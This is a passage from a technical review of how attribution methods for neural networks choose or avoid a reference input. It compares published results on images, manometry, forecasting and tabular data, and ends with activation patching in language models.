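| Average over 50 generated versions | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

The generated reference helps most on manometry, as expected. It doesn't help on the chest X-rays, although a collapsed lung also shows up partly as something missing. Geiger and colleagues report that their autoencoder sometimes failed to produce realistic X-rays. The score measures only whether the map highlights what doctors consider diseased, and the network may have relied on something else.

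In manometry, anyone who asks what makes a recording abnormal has a reason to compare it with a normal one, so the example doesn't show that some questions justify no reference. The difficulty is producing the normal recording. The method offers less to someone who asks why a recording counts as normal. If the classifier is already confident that it is normal, the search for a normal reference stops at once and returns almost the same recording, leaving almost nothing to attribute. The reference would have to come from one of the other five classes in the data, and the question doesn't indicate which.

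Mamalakis and colleagues expect choosing a reference to be easier in classification than in regression, where the output is a quantity such as a temperature. They reason that the classes already provide a contrast, so a single uninformative reference should suffice. But the manometry network is a classifier, and the input usually chosen as an uninformative reference was informative. *FRInGe* (2026) describes a proposal to define "no information" by the output, as an input that leaves the classifier as undecided as possible between its classes. This definition has no direct equivalent for a network that outputs only a temperature.

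Forecasting gives better support for the fourth step. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that is a standard example of chaos. Over time the system settles into a set of states called the attractor. The all-zero state lies outside the attractor, so a comparison with zero explains the forecast relative to a state the system never visits. Standardising the data makes zero the average state, but the system may not be able to reach that state either.

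For dynamical systems in general, Higgs and colleagues call the "null" state ambiguous. They suggest using the average conditions for the date, a reference forecast or another member of the ensemble (a set of forecasts for the same period). Each suits some question. The average for the date would help explain why tomorrow will be unusually warm, and another ensemble member would help explain why two forecasts disagree. But a forecaster who just wants to know which of today's conditions produced tomorrow's forecast has no reason to prefer any of them. Researchers who study language models face a similar choice when they look for a counterfactual prompt, one that differs from the original in one respect.

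A common response is to average over many references. Expected Gradients, for example, averages Integrated Gradients over references drawn from the training data. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* raises the worry that this has "simply postponed the problem", because the user now has to choose a distribution. In some fields, the question being asked also determines which distribution to use. *FRInGe* cites work in particle physics, where physicists want to distinguish a signal from ordinary collisions, called background events. In that work, averaging over background events gave more meaningful attributions than a zero reference, but the forecaster has no such background to use.

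### How much the choice changes the result

Haug and colleagues tested six kinds of reference on five tabular datasets, covering movement sensors, card fraud, crime rates, spam and criminal defendants. They used four explainers: Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Deep SHAP and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that needs only the model's outputs. For each combination, they replaced the most highly attributed features with random noise and measured the drop in the model's accuracy, using the F1 score. A large drop means the explainer had found features the model relied on.

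No reference was best throughout. Constant values, blurred inputs, noise around the input and samples from the training data generally did well. Uniform noise and the most distant data point often did no better than a random control. But uniform noise was among the best references in the image tests of *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, so success in one field is a poor guide to another. Haug and colleagues suspect that uniform noise produces unrealistic rows in a table, where columns have very different distributions. The choice of reference made no difference on the fraud data. These results are evidence against a universal default, but they don't show that any of the five tables lacked a justified reference, because the test measures how well a ranking finds influential features, not whether the comparison suits a question.

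Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, measured the effect on images with DiffID, a score that combines two tests. The deletion test removes pixels, starting with those with the highest attributions, and tracks how the model's confidence falls. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order and tracks how the confidence rises. DiffID is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. The results below are for the ResNet18 classifier on 500 ImageNet photographs.

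| Explainer | Zero (black) | Mean colour | Blurred input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The two variants replace the straight line between x′ and x with another path. The guided version first changes the pixels with the smallest gradients, and the spectral version adds the coarse structure of the image before the details. Switching from a black to a blurred reference nearly doubles the score of ordinary Integrated Gradients. This gain of 0.147 is larger than the guided version's lead of 0.098 when both start from black. With a blurred reference, the ordinary version overtakes the guided one.

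Each of the three methods has a different best reference, so Kim and colleagues could not recommend one for all of them. The spectral version varies by only 0.032, which suggests that a better path can make the choice of reference less important. These results come from one network and one score, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* had already warned that such tests feed the model unfamiliar images. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) adds that the value a test uses to replace removed pixels can favour particular methods.

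The choice of reference can change an explanation even when the faithfulness scores stay stable. *OperatorSHAP* compares a zero reference with the mean of each sample on two physical problems, including fluid flow through a porous material. The faithfulness scores hardly changed, but for one porous-flow sample, the two attribution maps differed so much that a user would have to interpret them differently. Both maps can score well because each is faithful to the comparison with its own reference.

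In one case, the choice of reference seems to matter little. Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, trained a network to detect depression from recordings of the brain's electrical activity in 70 patients and 70 healthy people. They used Integrated Gradients with two references to rank the 19 electrodes by importance, and the rankings agreed closely across all five rounds of cross-validation.

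This result is weaker than it looks. Šarčević and Frid describe the second reference as random noise with the mean and variance of the training data in their methods section, but as "subject-specific" in their results. If it was the noise, both references were centred on the same average signal, because standardising the recordings had set their mean to zero. The rankings also come from absolute attributions averaged over time, segments and people, so large differences between individual explanations could have cancelled out. Still, the study suggests that the choice of reference matters less for a rough ranking of electrodes across many patients than for explaining a single diagnosis.

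### What an explicit reference makes possible

The reference is also useful because it lets users specify what they want to know. Higgs and colleagues write that an explicit reference "states the question being asked". Mamalakis and colleagues see a benefit in attribution having no single solution, since scientists can use one network to investigate several questions.

The plain gradient depends only on the network and the map for 2022, so it gives the same numbers whether someone asks why 2022 was warmer than the nineteenth century or why it was cooler than 2025. Gradient × input and the standard forms of LRP can answer neither question, because their reference is fixed at zero. Reference-based explainers therefore apply more widely to questions that name an alternative for comparison.

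Users benefit only if they choose the reference deliberately and report it. Mamalakis and colleagues found that geoscientists who apply attribution methods typically don't discuss the reference. *OperatorSHAP* recommends publishing it with the attributions, and Sarpong and Commey include it in their checklist of choices that researchers should report.

One can take the defence further and deny that needing a reference is a limitation. If attribution is ill-defined without a reference, the question "Why 15.4°C?" is incomplete, and failing to answer it is not a flaw in Integrated Gradients. This argument is convincing for contributions, because even in the capital model an investment has no definite contribution until someone fixes the reference, whatever the method.

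The defence doesn't cover questions about sensitivity. A forecaster can ask how tomorrow's forecast would respond to a slightly higher temperature today, and the gradient measures this without any null state. Higgs and colleagues point out that weather forecasters already compute the same quantity, called adjoint sensitivity, for their physical models. The fourth step of the argument therefore holds in a limited form. Where no reference makes sense, reference-based explainers can't produce useful results. The gradient can still measure the model's response to small changes, but it doesn't supply the missing contributions.

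### Needing a reference and needing access to the model

An explainer's coverage also depends on how much access to the model it needs. Kim and colleagues divide attribution methods into those that use gradients or other internal information and those that need only inputs and outputs. When we consider both this access and the need for a reference, neither family of explainers is simply narrower than the other.

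| Explainer | Does the user supply a reference? | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, Baseline Shapley, KernelSHAP | yes | outputs for chosen inputs |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | gradients |
| DeepLIFT, Deep SHAP | yes | activations, weights and a rule for each kind of layer |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient × input | no | gradients |
| Grad-CAM | no | gradients and a suitable convolutional layer |
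| LRP | no | activations, weights and a rule for each kind of layer |

The explainers in the top row work on any model that returns a number. Haug and colleagues ran KernelSHAP on a support vector machine, which isn't a neural network, and ran the other three explainers on a neural network. Šarčević and Frid ran occlusion without gradients, by setting short stretches of the signal to zero and recording the drop in the predicted probability.

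These methods need more computing time because of their independence. KernelSHAP's running time grows so quickly with the number of features that Haug and colleagues cut their test on the movement data, which has 561 features, to 400 observations. They also found that its results got worse on the tables with many columns, where computing enough samples would have taken too long.

All the explainers in the table that need no reference need access to the model's internals. The plain gradient also requires a differentiable model, which rules out decision trees. A tree's output is constant between jumps, so its derivative is zero there and undefined at the jumps. With a smooth model, someone who can see only the outputs could estimate the gradient by changing each feature slightly, but this would not help with a tree. Occlusion and SHAP work on trees because they replace a feature with a value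 far enough away to cross a jump.

Grad-CAM has stricter requirements. Šarčević and Frid applied it to the last convolutional block of their network, where it showed roughly which moments of a recording mattered but not which electrodes. To get a value for each electrode, they had to add gradient × input, which brought back a comparison with zero. LRP needs a propagation rule for every layer, and Higgs and colleagues consider each rule a design choice that researchers should justify. A new type of layer needs a new rule before LRP can run.

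Whether it is more limiting to need a reference or to need access to the model's internals depends on the user's situation. An auditor who can only submit applications to a lender's model can't use gradients, Grad-CAM or LRP, but can use a typical approved applicant as a natural reference. A forecaster who has built a neural network can compute any gradient, but may have no suitable reference state of the atmosphere to compare with today's.

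## Explainers that ask for no reference, and what they assume instead

A forecaster who has no suitable reference state can still use an explainer that needs only the model and the input. But Sarpong and Commey write that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". Without a reference, the meaning of a method's numbers has to depend on some other assumption, perhaps a noise level, a measure of distance or a rule for when to stop searching. This assumption replaces the reference in some methods, but in others it effectively specifies how to produce one.

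### The gradient and Grad-CAM

Using the plain gradient assumes that the user wants to know how the model behaves immediately around the input. This local view can mislead when the function saturates. In the earlier example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), the slope is 1 below x = 1 but zero at x = 2, so the gradient at x = 2 doesn't show that the output would fall if x dropped below 1.

Sundararajan and colleagues point out that guided backpropagation and deconvolutional networks, which are related to the gradient, have the same weakness. Both pass a signal back through a ReLU only if it is on at the input, and in this example it is off. They report that in photographs this problem leads gradients to highlight irrelevant features.

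Grad-CAM also uses gradients, but it takes them at a layer the user chooses, usually the last convolutional one. This can avoid saturation, because in many modern networks only an averaging step and one linear layer separate the last convolutional layer from the class scores. The scores are then a linear function of the activations, so their gradient is the same everywhere. However, the explanation leaves out how the pixels produced the activations. Grad-CAM also multiplies by the activations, which brings in the hidden reference of zero activation described earlier.

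### Sampling around the input

SmoothGrad replaces the gradient's infinitesimal neighbourhood with one of finite width. It averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, which is the same as taking the gradient of the model's average output over those copies. SmoothGrad therefore describes a blurred version of the model, and the noise level sets the amount of blur.

In the saturated example, the average slope at x = 2 is the share of noisy copies that fall below 1. With a standard deviation of 0.4, a fifth of the range from 0 to 2, that share is 0.006, so noise at the level Smilkov and colleagues found best for images would barely help here. The share rises to 0.16 with a standard deviation of 1 and 0.31 with a standard deviation of 2. Each value describes a neighbourhood of a different size, so none of the three is the right one. SmoothGrad still has no reference, because its noise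 is centred on x and its formula doesn't multiply by the distance to another point.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered copies of the input, giving more weight to copies close to the original. For an image, it switches off random groups of patches and fits a linear model that predicts the output from whether each patch is on or off. RISE, by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), covers the image with random masks and scores each pixel by the average output over the masks that leave it visible.

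Both need a distribution of perturbations, and usually also a value to put in place of whatever they hide. Sarpong and Commey describe a mask as a blend between the input and a reference, so the fill value is itself a reference. In the capital model, C = 1.05 x₁ + 10 x₂, LIME's coefficients depend on these choices. If LIME switches the investments off by setting them to zero, the coefficients are 105,000 and 10,000, the same as Integrated Gradients from zero. If it replaces them with the average investor's 60,000 and 3,000 dollars, the coefficients are 42,000 and −20,000. If it adds random noise to the two amounts and fits a line to the results, the coefficients are 1.05 and 10, which is the gradient. So whether a LIME explanation uses a reference depends on how the software perturbed the input.

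### The smallest change that alters the prediction

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, set out to avoid removing features at all. They object that filling removed features with a reference value favours features far from that value. With a black fill, for instance, an explanation can miss a dark-coloured dog. Their alternative is to ask how small a change to a set of features is enough to alter the predicted class. For a set S and an input of class y, they define

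ε(S) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which the class of x + δ is not y, where δ is zero outside S

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, measured as Euclidean distance. A good set of relevant features should have a small ε, since a slight change to them flips the prediction, and the remaining features should have a large one.

Computing ε exactly is intractable for modern networks, so Hsieh and colleagues estimate it with projected gradient descent, a standard way to construct adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them). After every step, they reset the features outside S to their original values. Any successful attack gives an upper bound on ε.

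To turn this criterion into an explainer, they build the relevant set one feature at a time. The simple version, Greedy, adds whichever feature improves ε most. It can miss two features that matter only together, so a second version, Greedy-AS, works as follows:

1. Draw random groups of the features not yet chosen.
2. Add each group to the features already chosen and estimate ε for the result.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts ε from which features were in the group.
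4. Add the features with the best coefficients to the chosen set, and repeat.

The coefficients estimate the Banzhaf value, which is similar to the Shapley value but gives every group of players equal weight. The order in which features enter the set determines their ranking.

The table shows results for handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs (ImageNet), averaged over 100 examples each. Each figure is the area under the curve of ε plotted against the number of top-ranked features. Integrated Gradients and SHAP used a reference of zero.

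| Explainer | MNIST, top features (lower is better) | MNIST, the rest (higher is better) | ImageNet, top features (lower is better) | ImageNet, the rest (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 91.72 | 88.00 | 45.53 | 27.13 |
| Integrated Gradients | 91.97 | 85.98 | 46.28 | 26.01 |
| Expected Gradients | 91.05 | 93.24 | 48.82 | 26.88 |
| SHAP | 101.49 | 75.48 | 60.02 | 18.25 |
| Greedy-AS | 82.81 | 98.01 | 43.97 | 31.62 |

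Greedy-AS performs best throughout, as expected of a method that optimises the score. More surprisingly, the plain gradient beats Integrated Gradients in all four columns. Hsieh and colleagues conjecture that the plain gradient does well because it assumes no reference value.

A simpler explanation is that the gradient's good score may reflect little more than the fact that the test and the gradient both measure sensitivity. Suppose a bank classes the investor in the capital model as "secure" if the prediction is at least 110,000 dollars. The prediction is 115,000, and it reaches the boundary if the first investment falls by about 4,762 dollars or the second by 500. The second investment therefore ranks first, as it does by gradient. In any linear model, the set of features with the largest weights has the smallest ε, so ranking by the gradient is optimal.

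The design of a deletion test favours Greedy-AS less. Hsieh and colleagues ran one by replacing the top features with random values, where a lower score is better. On MNIST, Greedy-AS had the best score at 94, compared with 113 for Expected Gradients and 154 for the gradient. On ImageNet, SHAP did better than Greedy-AS, scoring 143 to its 220. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that SHAP's result comes from pixels that are easy to disturb but meaningless, because its maps look noisy. That may be so, but the same could be true of Greedy-AS, since it ranks features by their vulnerability to attack.

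On the digit images, Greedy-AS highlights black areas as well as white strokes, for example where an extra stroke would turn a 1 into a 4 or a 7. This is an advantage over occlusion with a black fill, which can't highlight black areas because covering a black pixel with black changes nothing.

The method also handles contrastive questions. The user names another class, and the method searches for the smallest change that produces it. When a user asks why a 7 is not a 9, the method highlights the upper left of the digit, where a stroke would close the loop; when the other class is 2, it highlights the lower right. A user can therefore specify an alternative without supplying a second input, as long as the alternative is a class.

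The method uses a measure of distance instead of a reference, so the result depends on the units of the features, as the gradient does. The model must also output classes, or the user must set a threshold, as the bank did. Each search ends at a second input just across the boundary, but the explanation uses only its distance. That distance has a definite correct value, which a better attack would approximate more closely.

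### Averaging over many references

The remaining methods build on Integrated Gradients, and all of them send a path from the input to some other point. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, show that any such explainer amounts to two choices: how to pick the reference, and how to connect it to the input. If γ(t) is the path from x′ at t = 0 to x at t = 1, the attribution is

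φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (γ(t)) × γᵢ′(t) dt

where γᵢ′(t) is the speed at which feature i changes. The attributions always sum to f(x) − f(x′). With the endpoints fixed, a different path can only move credit between features. This gives a practical way to check a method that supposedly has no reference: find out what its attributions add up to.

Expected Gradients produces attributions that sum to f(x) minus the average output over the distribution that supplies its references. In the capital model, any population of investors with averages of 60,000 and 3,000 dollars gives attributions of 42,000 and −20,000, the same as using the average investor as the only reference.

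A single black reference gives every black pixel an attribution of zero. Averaging over many references avoids this problem because a pixel is unlikely to match all of them, but the choice of distribution still affects the result. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues observe in *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) that Expected Gradients with training photographs often overstates the importance of the background. Kavak and Wachinger instead draw random noise, clipped to the range of pixel values. Among 15 methods, ordinary straight-line Integrated Gradients averaged over these noise references came first on seven of their nine measures and second on the other two. That is a strong result for references that are easy to generate, but the method still compares the photograph with noise.

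*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) proposes drawing the references from the line between the input and an initial reference. This takes no more computation than ordinary Integrated Gradients, but someone still has to choose the initial reference.

Yang and colleagues choose references whose model outputs are close to the input's. Their method, Local Path Integration, groups the training images by the network's output scores, using nine clusters for one network and seven for another. It then subdivides each cluster and keeps one representative image per subdivision. To explain a new image, it finds the image's cluster and averages over paths from that cluster's representatives, giving more weight to representatives of larger subdivisions.

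Yang and colleagues motivate this with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. At (1.5, 1.5), the first feature has three times the weight of the second, but Integrated Gradients from zero gives 2.5 to the first and 3.5 to the second, because most of the path runs through the region where the second has more weight. They argue that a reference in the same region as the input restores the three-to-one ratio.

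It does so only if both features differ from the reference by the same amount. With the reference at (1.4, 1.1), which is in the right region, the attributions at (1.5, 1.5) are 0.3 and 0.4, so the second feature again has the larger attribution. A nearby reference keeps the path out of other regions, but its exact position still affects the attributions.

On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, Local Path Integration beat Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients and a third path method in both insertion and deletion tests. The plain gradient, which Yang and colleagues also tested, had a much better deletion score than Local Path Integration on one of the two networks (0.175 against 0.257; lower is better), although they write that Local Path Integration consistently outperforms all the related methods.

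Another proposal defines a neutral input as one on the decision boundary, where the network scores the classes equally. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, sample points on this boundary and select one for each input by a fixed criterion. Because the boundary contains infinitely many points, the reference depends on that criterion. They tested the method on synthetic data.

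It isn't clear that fitting the reference to each input helps in general. Geiger and colleagues found that their generated healthy version of each patient's recording gave better maps than a random healthy recording or the average of all healthy ones. Kavak and Wachinger, however, ran image generators backwards to get the noise that would produce each photograph, and used that noise as the reference. When they gave each photograph another one's noise instead, the deletion scores improved in every setting they tried. The results probably differ because a patient's healthy version shares the patient's anatomy, so subtracting it isolates the disease, whereas one noise image is much like another.

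### UNI: a reference from unlearning

Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024), in *UNI*, object that every fixed reference brings in an assumption of its own. A black image suggests that dark pixels are unimportant, and a blurred one suggests the same of smooth textures. UNI has the model produce a reference for each image in four steps:

1. Change the network's weights by one step in the direction that most increases its error on this image. Choi and colleagues call this "unlearning" the image.
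2. Record the class probabilities that the altered network gives for the image.
3. Return to the original network and search for a small change δ to the image that makes its probabilities match those of the altered network. The search takes ten gradient steps, and δ always has length 0.25.
4. Run ordinary Integrated Gradients from x′ = x + δ to x.

UNI still uses a reference in its last step, where it subtracts a computed x′ from x. Its attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′), apart from numerical error. Choi and colleagues describe the result as a better baseline, and they also make the stronger claim that UNI "eliminates all external assumptions except for the model's own predictive bias". But the user has to set the size of the unlearning step, the number and size of the search steps, and the length of δ. A different length gives a different reference, and neither the model nor the user's question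 determines which length is right.

Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of length 0.25 would alter each value by less than a thousandth. A change this small is closer to an adversarial example than to a picture with the object missing, although Choi and colleagues say that their reference can erase salient features. The short length also makes UNI roughly resemble the squared gradient, which amounts to a comparison with a point a tiny step away. The resemblance is only rough because UNI searches for a point that matches a set of probabilities, rather than following the steepest fall in the output.

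The reported results favour UNI. Confidence should rise steadily from the reference to the image. On a scale where 1 means perfectly steady, UNI scored 0.97 on ResNet-18 and Integrated Gradients from black scored 0.69. UNI's higher score is partly built in, because UNI searches for a nearby point with lower confidence. A more independent test correlates the attributions of random groups of pixels with the effect of removing those pixels. UNI had the highest correlation, or tied for it, on five of six networks, but the correlations are low. On ResNet-18, UNI scored 0.12 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.06, with standard deviations about as large as the scores.

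UNI's clearest advantage is stability. Choi and colleagues altered images slightly to disturb the explanation without changing the predicted class, then compared the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels before and after. On a vision transformer, 40.7 per cent of them stayed the same for UNI, against 17.1 per cent for Integrated Gradients and 19.6 per cent for the plain gradient. (The published rows for two other networks are identical in every digit, which suggests a copying error in one of them.)

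### FRInGe: a reference among the predictions

In *FRInGe*, the user specifies a prediction instead of an input, by default an even split over all classes. The method takes the square roots of the class probabilities, which places every possible prediction on the surface of a sphere. It then marks waypoints along the shortest arc from the current prediction to the even split. Starting from x, it changes the image step by step so that the network's predictions follow these waypoints, and adds up the gradients along the way.

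The search often stops before reaching its target. On ResNet-50, the target was a prediction split evenly over 1,000 classes, but the final predictions were on average about as undecided as an even split over 88, even without the usual cap on how far the image can move per step. The attributions then explain the difference between the photograph and whatever image the search reached, as *FRInGe* states. The method still uses a reference image, but the user specifies only the prediction it should produce. The user can also contrast two classes by choosing a tie between them as the target.

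FRInGe also penalises roughness in the image to keep the changes from looking like speckle, an assumption that would need replacing for other kinds of data. On five of six networks, it scored better than every outside method tested when the measure accounted for the size of the attributions. On deletion, however, SmoothGrad did better than the full version of FRInGe on both ResNet-18 and Inception-v3. FRInGe is also slow, taking 55 seconds per image on ResNet-18, compared with 3 seconds for Integrated Gradients with 300 steps.

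### SIGMA: a path that ends when confidence is gone

In 2026, Henry, Ruget and colleagues, in *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution*, presented SIGMA, which they call "baseline-free". It works as follows:

1. Start at the input, x₀ = x, and draw a random pattern that assigns +1 or −1 to every pixel.
2. Measure the network's confidence in the original class with a small multiple of the pattern added to the image, and again with it subtracted.
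3. Move the image along the pattern in the direction that lowers confidence, by an amount proportional to the difference between the two measurements.
4. Compute the gradient at the new image and scale it so that its entries sum to the drop in confidence since the last step. Add the result to the running total.
5. Repeat with a new pattern until confidence falls below 1 per cent.

Because the patterns are random, each run takes a different path, and Henry and colleagues average over seven runs. If gₖᵢ is the gradient for pixel i after step k, the attribution from one run is

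φᵢ = Σₖ gₖᵢ × [f(xₖ₋₁) − f(xₖ)] / Σⱼ gₖⱼ

Summing over the pixels cancels the denominator and leaves f(x) − f(x_N), where x_N is the last image. Henry and colleagues present this as completeness, so SIGMA, like every method with this property, explains a difference between two inputs. The user didn't choose x_N and may never look at it.

SIGMA's reference also varies between runs. In seven runs on a photograph of a goldfish, the paths ended at images that the network classified as a loggerhead turtle, a tiger shark or a hammerhead, though all of them still looked like goldfish to a person. A user who picks a reference knows what it is, whereas SIGMA's depends on the random patterns. Averaging over runs therefore uses a small sample of references, much as Expected Gradients does.

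SIGMA does differ from other path methods in that its formula never multiplies by the distance a pixel has moved. In the capital model, the gradient is (1.05, 10) everywhere. Along any path on which the predicted capital falls from 115,000 to zero, SIGMA's formula would give 10,928 dollars to the first investment and 104,072 to the second. These amounts add up to the full 115,000, as they would with a reference-based method, but they rank the investments in the same order as the gradient.

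The scaling in step 4 can also go wrong. For f = x₁ − x₂, the two derivatives sum to zero, so the published formula divides by zero. For f = x₁ − 2x₂, they sum to −1, so the signs flip and x₁, which raises the score, receives a negative attribution.

Henry and colleagues tested SIGMA on 1,000 images from each of three datasets. "Recovery" in the table measures how quickly the network's confidence returns as pixels reappear in order of attribution. "Overlap" and "pointing" compare the attribution map with areas that experts marked.

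| Test | SIGMA | Integrated Gradients (black) | Guided Integrated Gradients (black) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet50: recovery | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer: recovery | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Lung nodules: recovery | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Lung nodules: overlap | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Lung nodules: pointing | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Baggage X-rays: recovery | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
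| Baggage X-rays: overlap | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Baggage X-rays: pointing | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.53 |

SIGMA leads in most rows, but often narrowly. On lung scans, the strongest point of SIGMA's map fell inside the nodule far less often than with Integrated Gradients. Both competing methods used a black image as their reference, and Kim and colleagues found that a blurred reference nearly doubled the score of Integrated Gradients on one network. The comparison therefore shows that SIGMA can match methods that use a common default reference, but it doesn't show that SIGMA outperforms methods that use a well-chosen one.

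### Automated references and the cases that had none

With UNI, FRInGe and SIGMA, the user doesn't have to choose a reference input, which helps anyone who would otherwise accept a default of zero. But in all three, the search settings determine the reference. A longer δ in UNI or another random pattern in SIGMA gives a different reference, whereas a better search in Greedy-AS gets closer to a quantity defined in advance.

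These three methods also don't help the forecaster, because they rely on class probabilities and the network outputs only tomorrow's temperature. Expected Gradients works on such a network, as does Local Path Integration in principle, but with both the forecaster must again choose which past states to compare with today's. Of the methods in this section, only the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME with added noise can explain the forecast without such a comparison.

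In *DiffCAM* (2025), Li, Zhao and colleagues added a reference to the Grad-CAM family, which otherwise uses none. Their example is a model that predicts whether students pass a language test from their reading and writing scores, relying mostly on writing. One student fails despite writing as well as the average student who passed. A gradient points to writing because the prediction is most sensitive to it, but compared with the students who passed, this student is weak only in reading.

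DiffCAM therefore needs a group of reference examples. It averages each channel of the last convolutional layer over the image to get a list of numbers z, and does the same for every reference example. If μ is the mean of the reference lists and S a matrix describing how they vary, the channel weights are

w = S⁻¹ (z − μ)

These weights are larger for channels where the image differs from the group more than the group's members differ from each other. The map is the weighted sum of the channels' grids, as in Grad-CAM.

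With healthy and diseased chest X-rays, DiffCAM located pneumonia somewhat better than Grad-CAM, scoring 0.492 against 0.467 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Its reference also lets it explain why a 9 is not a 0, or what makes one 0 unusual among other 0s. Because it uses the reference instead of a class score, it works on networks that only extract features and predict nothing. Grad-CAM can't be used on those networks because they have no class score to differentiate.

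In the table, the verdict "automated" means that the method still compares the input with a second input, which a procedure selects. The table omits gradient × input and LRP, whose formulas have a built-in reference of zero.

| Method | What the user must supply | What takes the place of a chosen reference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | nothing | an infinitesimal neighbourhood | no reference |
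| SmoothGrad, LIME with added noise | a noise level and a number of samples | a neighbourhood of finite width | no reference |
| Greedy-AS | a measure of distance and an attack | the smallest change that alters the class | no reference, but needs classes |
| Grad-CAM | a layer | zero activation at that layer | hidden reference |
| LIME and RISE with masks | a distribution of masks and a fill value | the fill value | reference under another name |
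| Expected Gradients | a distribution of references | an average over that distribution | explicit reference |
| Local Path Integration | training data and a number of clusters | training examples with similar outputs | automated |
| Boundary search (Morasso and colleagues) | a selection criterion | a point on the decision boundary | automated |
| UNI | step sizes and the length of δ | a nearby input that imitates unlearning | automated |
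| FRInGe | a target prediction, step limits and smoothing | the input at which the search ends | automated, with the target set by the user |
| SIGMA | step sizes and a stopping level | low-confidence inputs from random searches | automated |
| DiffCAM | a group of reference examples | nothing | explicit reference |

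## Counterfactual prompts in the study of language models

Most of the methods covered so far explain a model's output in terms of the features of its input. Researchers who study language models often want to explain it in terms of the model's internal components instead. Their standard methods also need a reference, usually a second prompt.

A language model takes a prompt as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns every possible next token a score called a logit. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately. The heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running sum called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. A circuit is a small set of these components, with the connections between them, that accounts for one behaviour of the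 model.

### Activation patching with one pair of prompts

The usual way to find a circuit is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome", and a second prompt, "The Louvre is in":

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save the activations of its components.
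2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the activation of one component, such as one layer's MLP, with the value saved from the Louvre run.
3. Record how far the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for every other component of interest.

A large shift means that the component carries information about the landmark. Let f be the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", and let aₖ and a′ₖ be the activations of component k on the Colosseum and Louvre prompts. Then

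effect of k = f(x) − f(x with aₖ replaced by a′ₖ)

This is the formula for occlusion, with an internal activation in place of a pixel. The Louvre prompt is the reference because it supplies the replacement value, as a grey patch does for an image. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) call the second prompt a "reference input" in *RelP*.

One can also patch the other way, copying Colosseum activations into the Louvre run to see which of them bring back "Rome". The two directions can give different results. For example, if the answer requires two heads, overwriting either one in the Colosseum run destroys the answer, but restoring only one in the Louvre run does not bring it back. If either head is enough, overwriting one leaves the answer intact, while restoring one brings it back. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat the first direction as a test of whether a component is necessary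 and the second as a test of whether it is sufficient.

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every component or connection, which is slow for large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, using the gradient at the original prompt:

effect of k ≈ (aₖ − a′ₖ) × ∂f/∂aₖ

The estimate can be poor where the model is strongly nonlinear. A common remedy is to average the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Each of these methods corresponds to one of the explainers for input features.

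| For input features | For internal components | How it measures the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Activation patching | swaps in the reference value and reruns the model |
| Gradient × (input − reference) | Attribution patching | slope at the input, times the distance from the reference |
| Integrated Gradients | Attribution patching with integrated gradients | average slope along the path, times the same distance |

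Edge attribution patching (EAP) is attribution patching that scores the connections between components instead of the components themselves. EAP-IG is the version that uses integrated gradients.

### The second prompt decides what patching can find

Patching with a reference prompt that replaces the Colosseum with the Louvre locates the components that represent the landmark. With the Italian prompt "Il Colosseo è dentro" as the reference, it would instead locate the components that represent the language. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this control over what is traced the main advantage of patching over setting activations to zero, which disrupts a component's processing of the language, the landmark and the fact all at once.

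They show the same thing on indirect object identification, the most studied task in the field. The model has to complete text such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

| Names in the second prompt | What patching can trace |
|---|---|
| John and Alice … John | where the model represents the names |
| John and Mary … Mary | the identity and position of the indirect object |
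| Mary and John … Mary | its identity but not its position, which stays the same |
| John and Mary … Alice | whether the model registers that a name is repeated |

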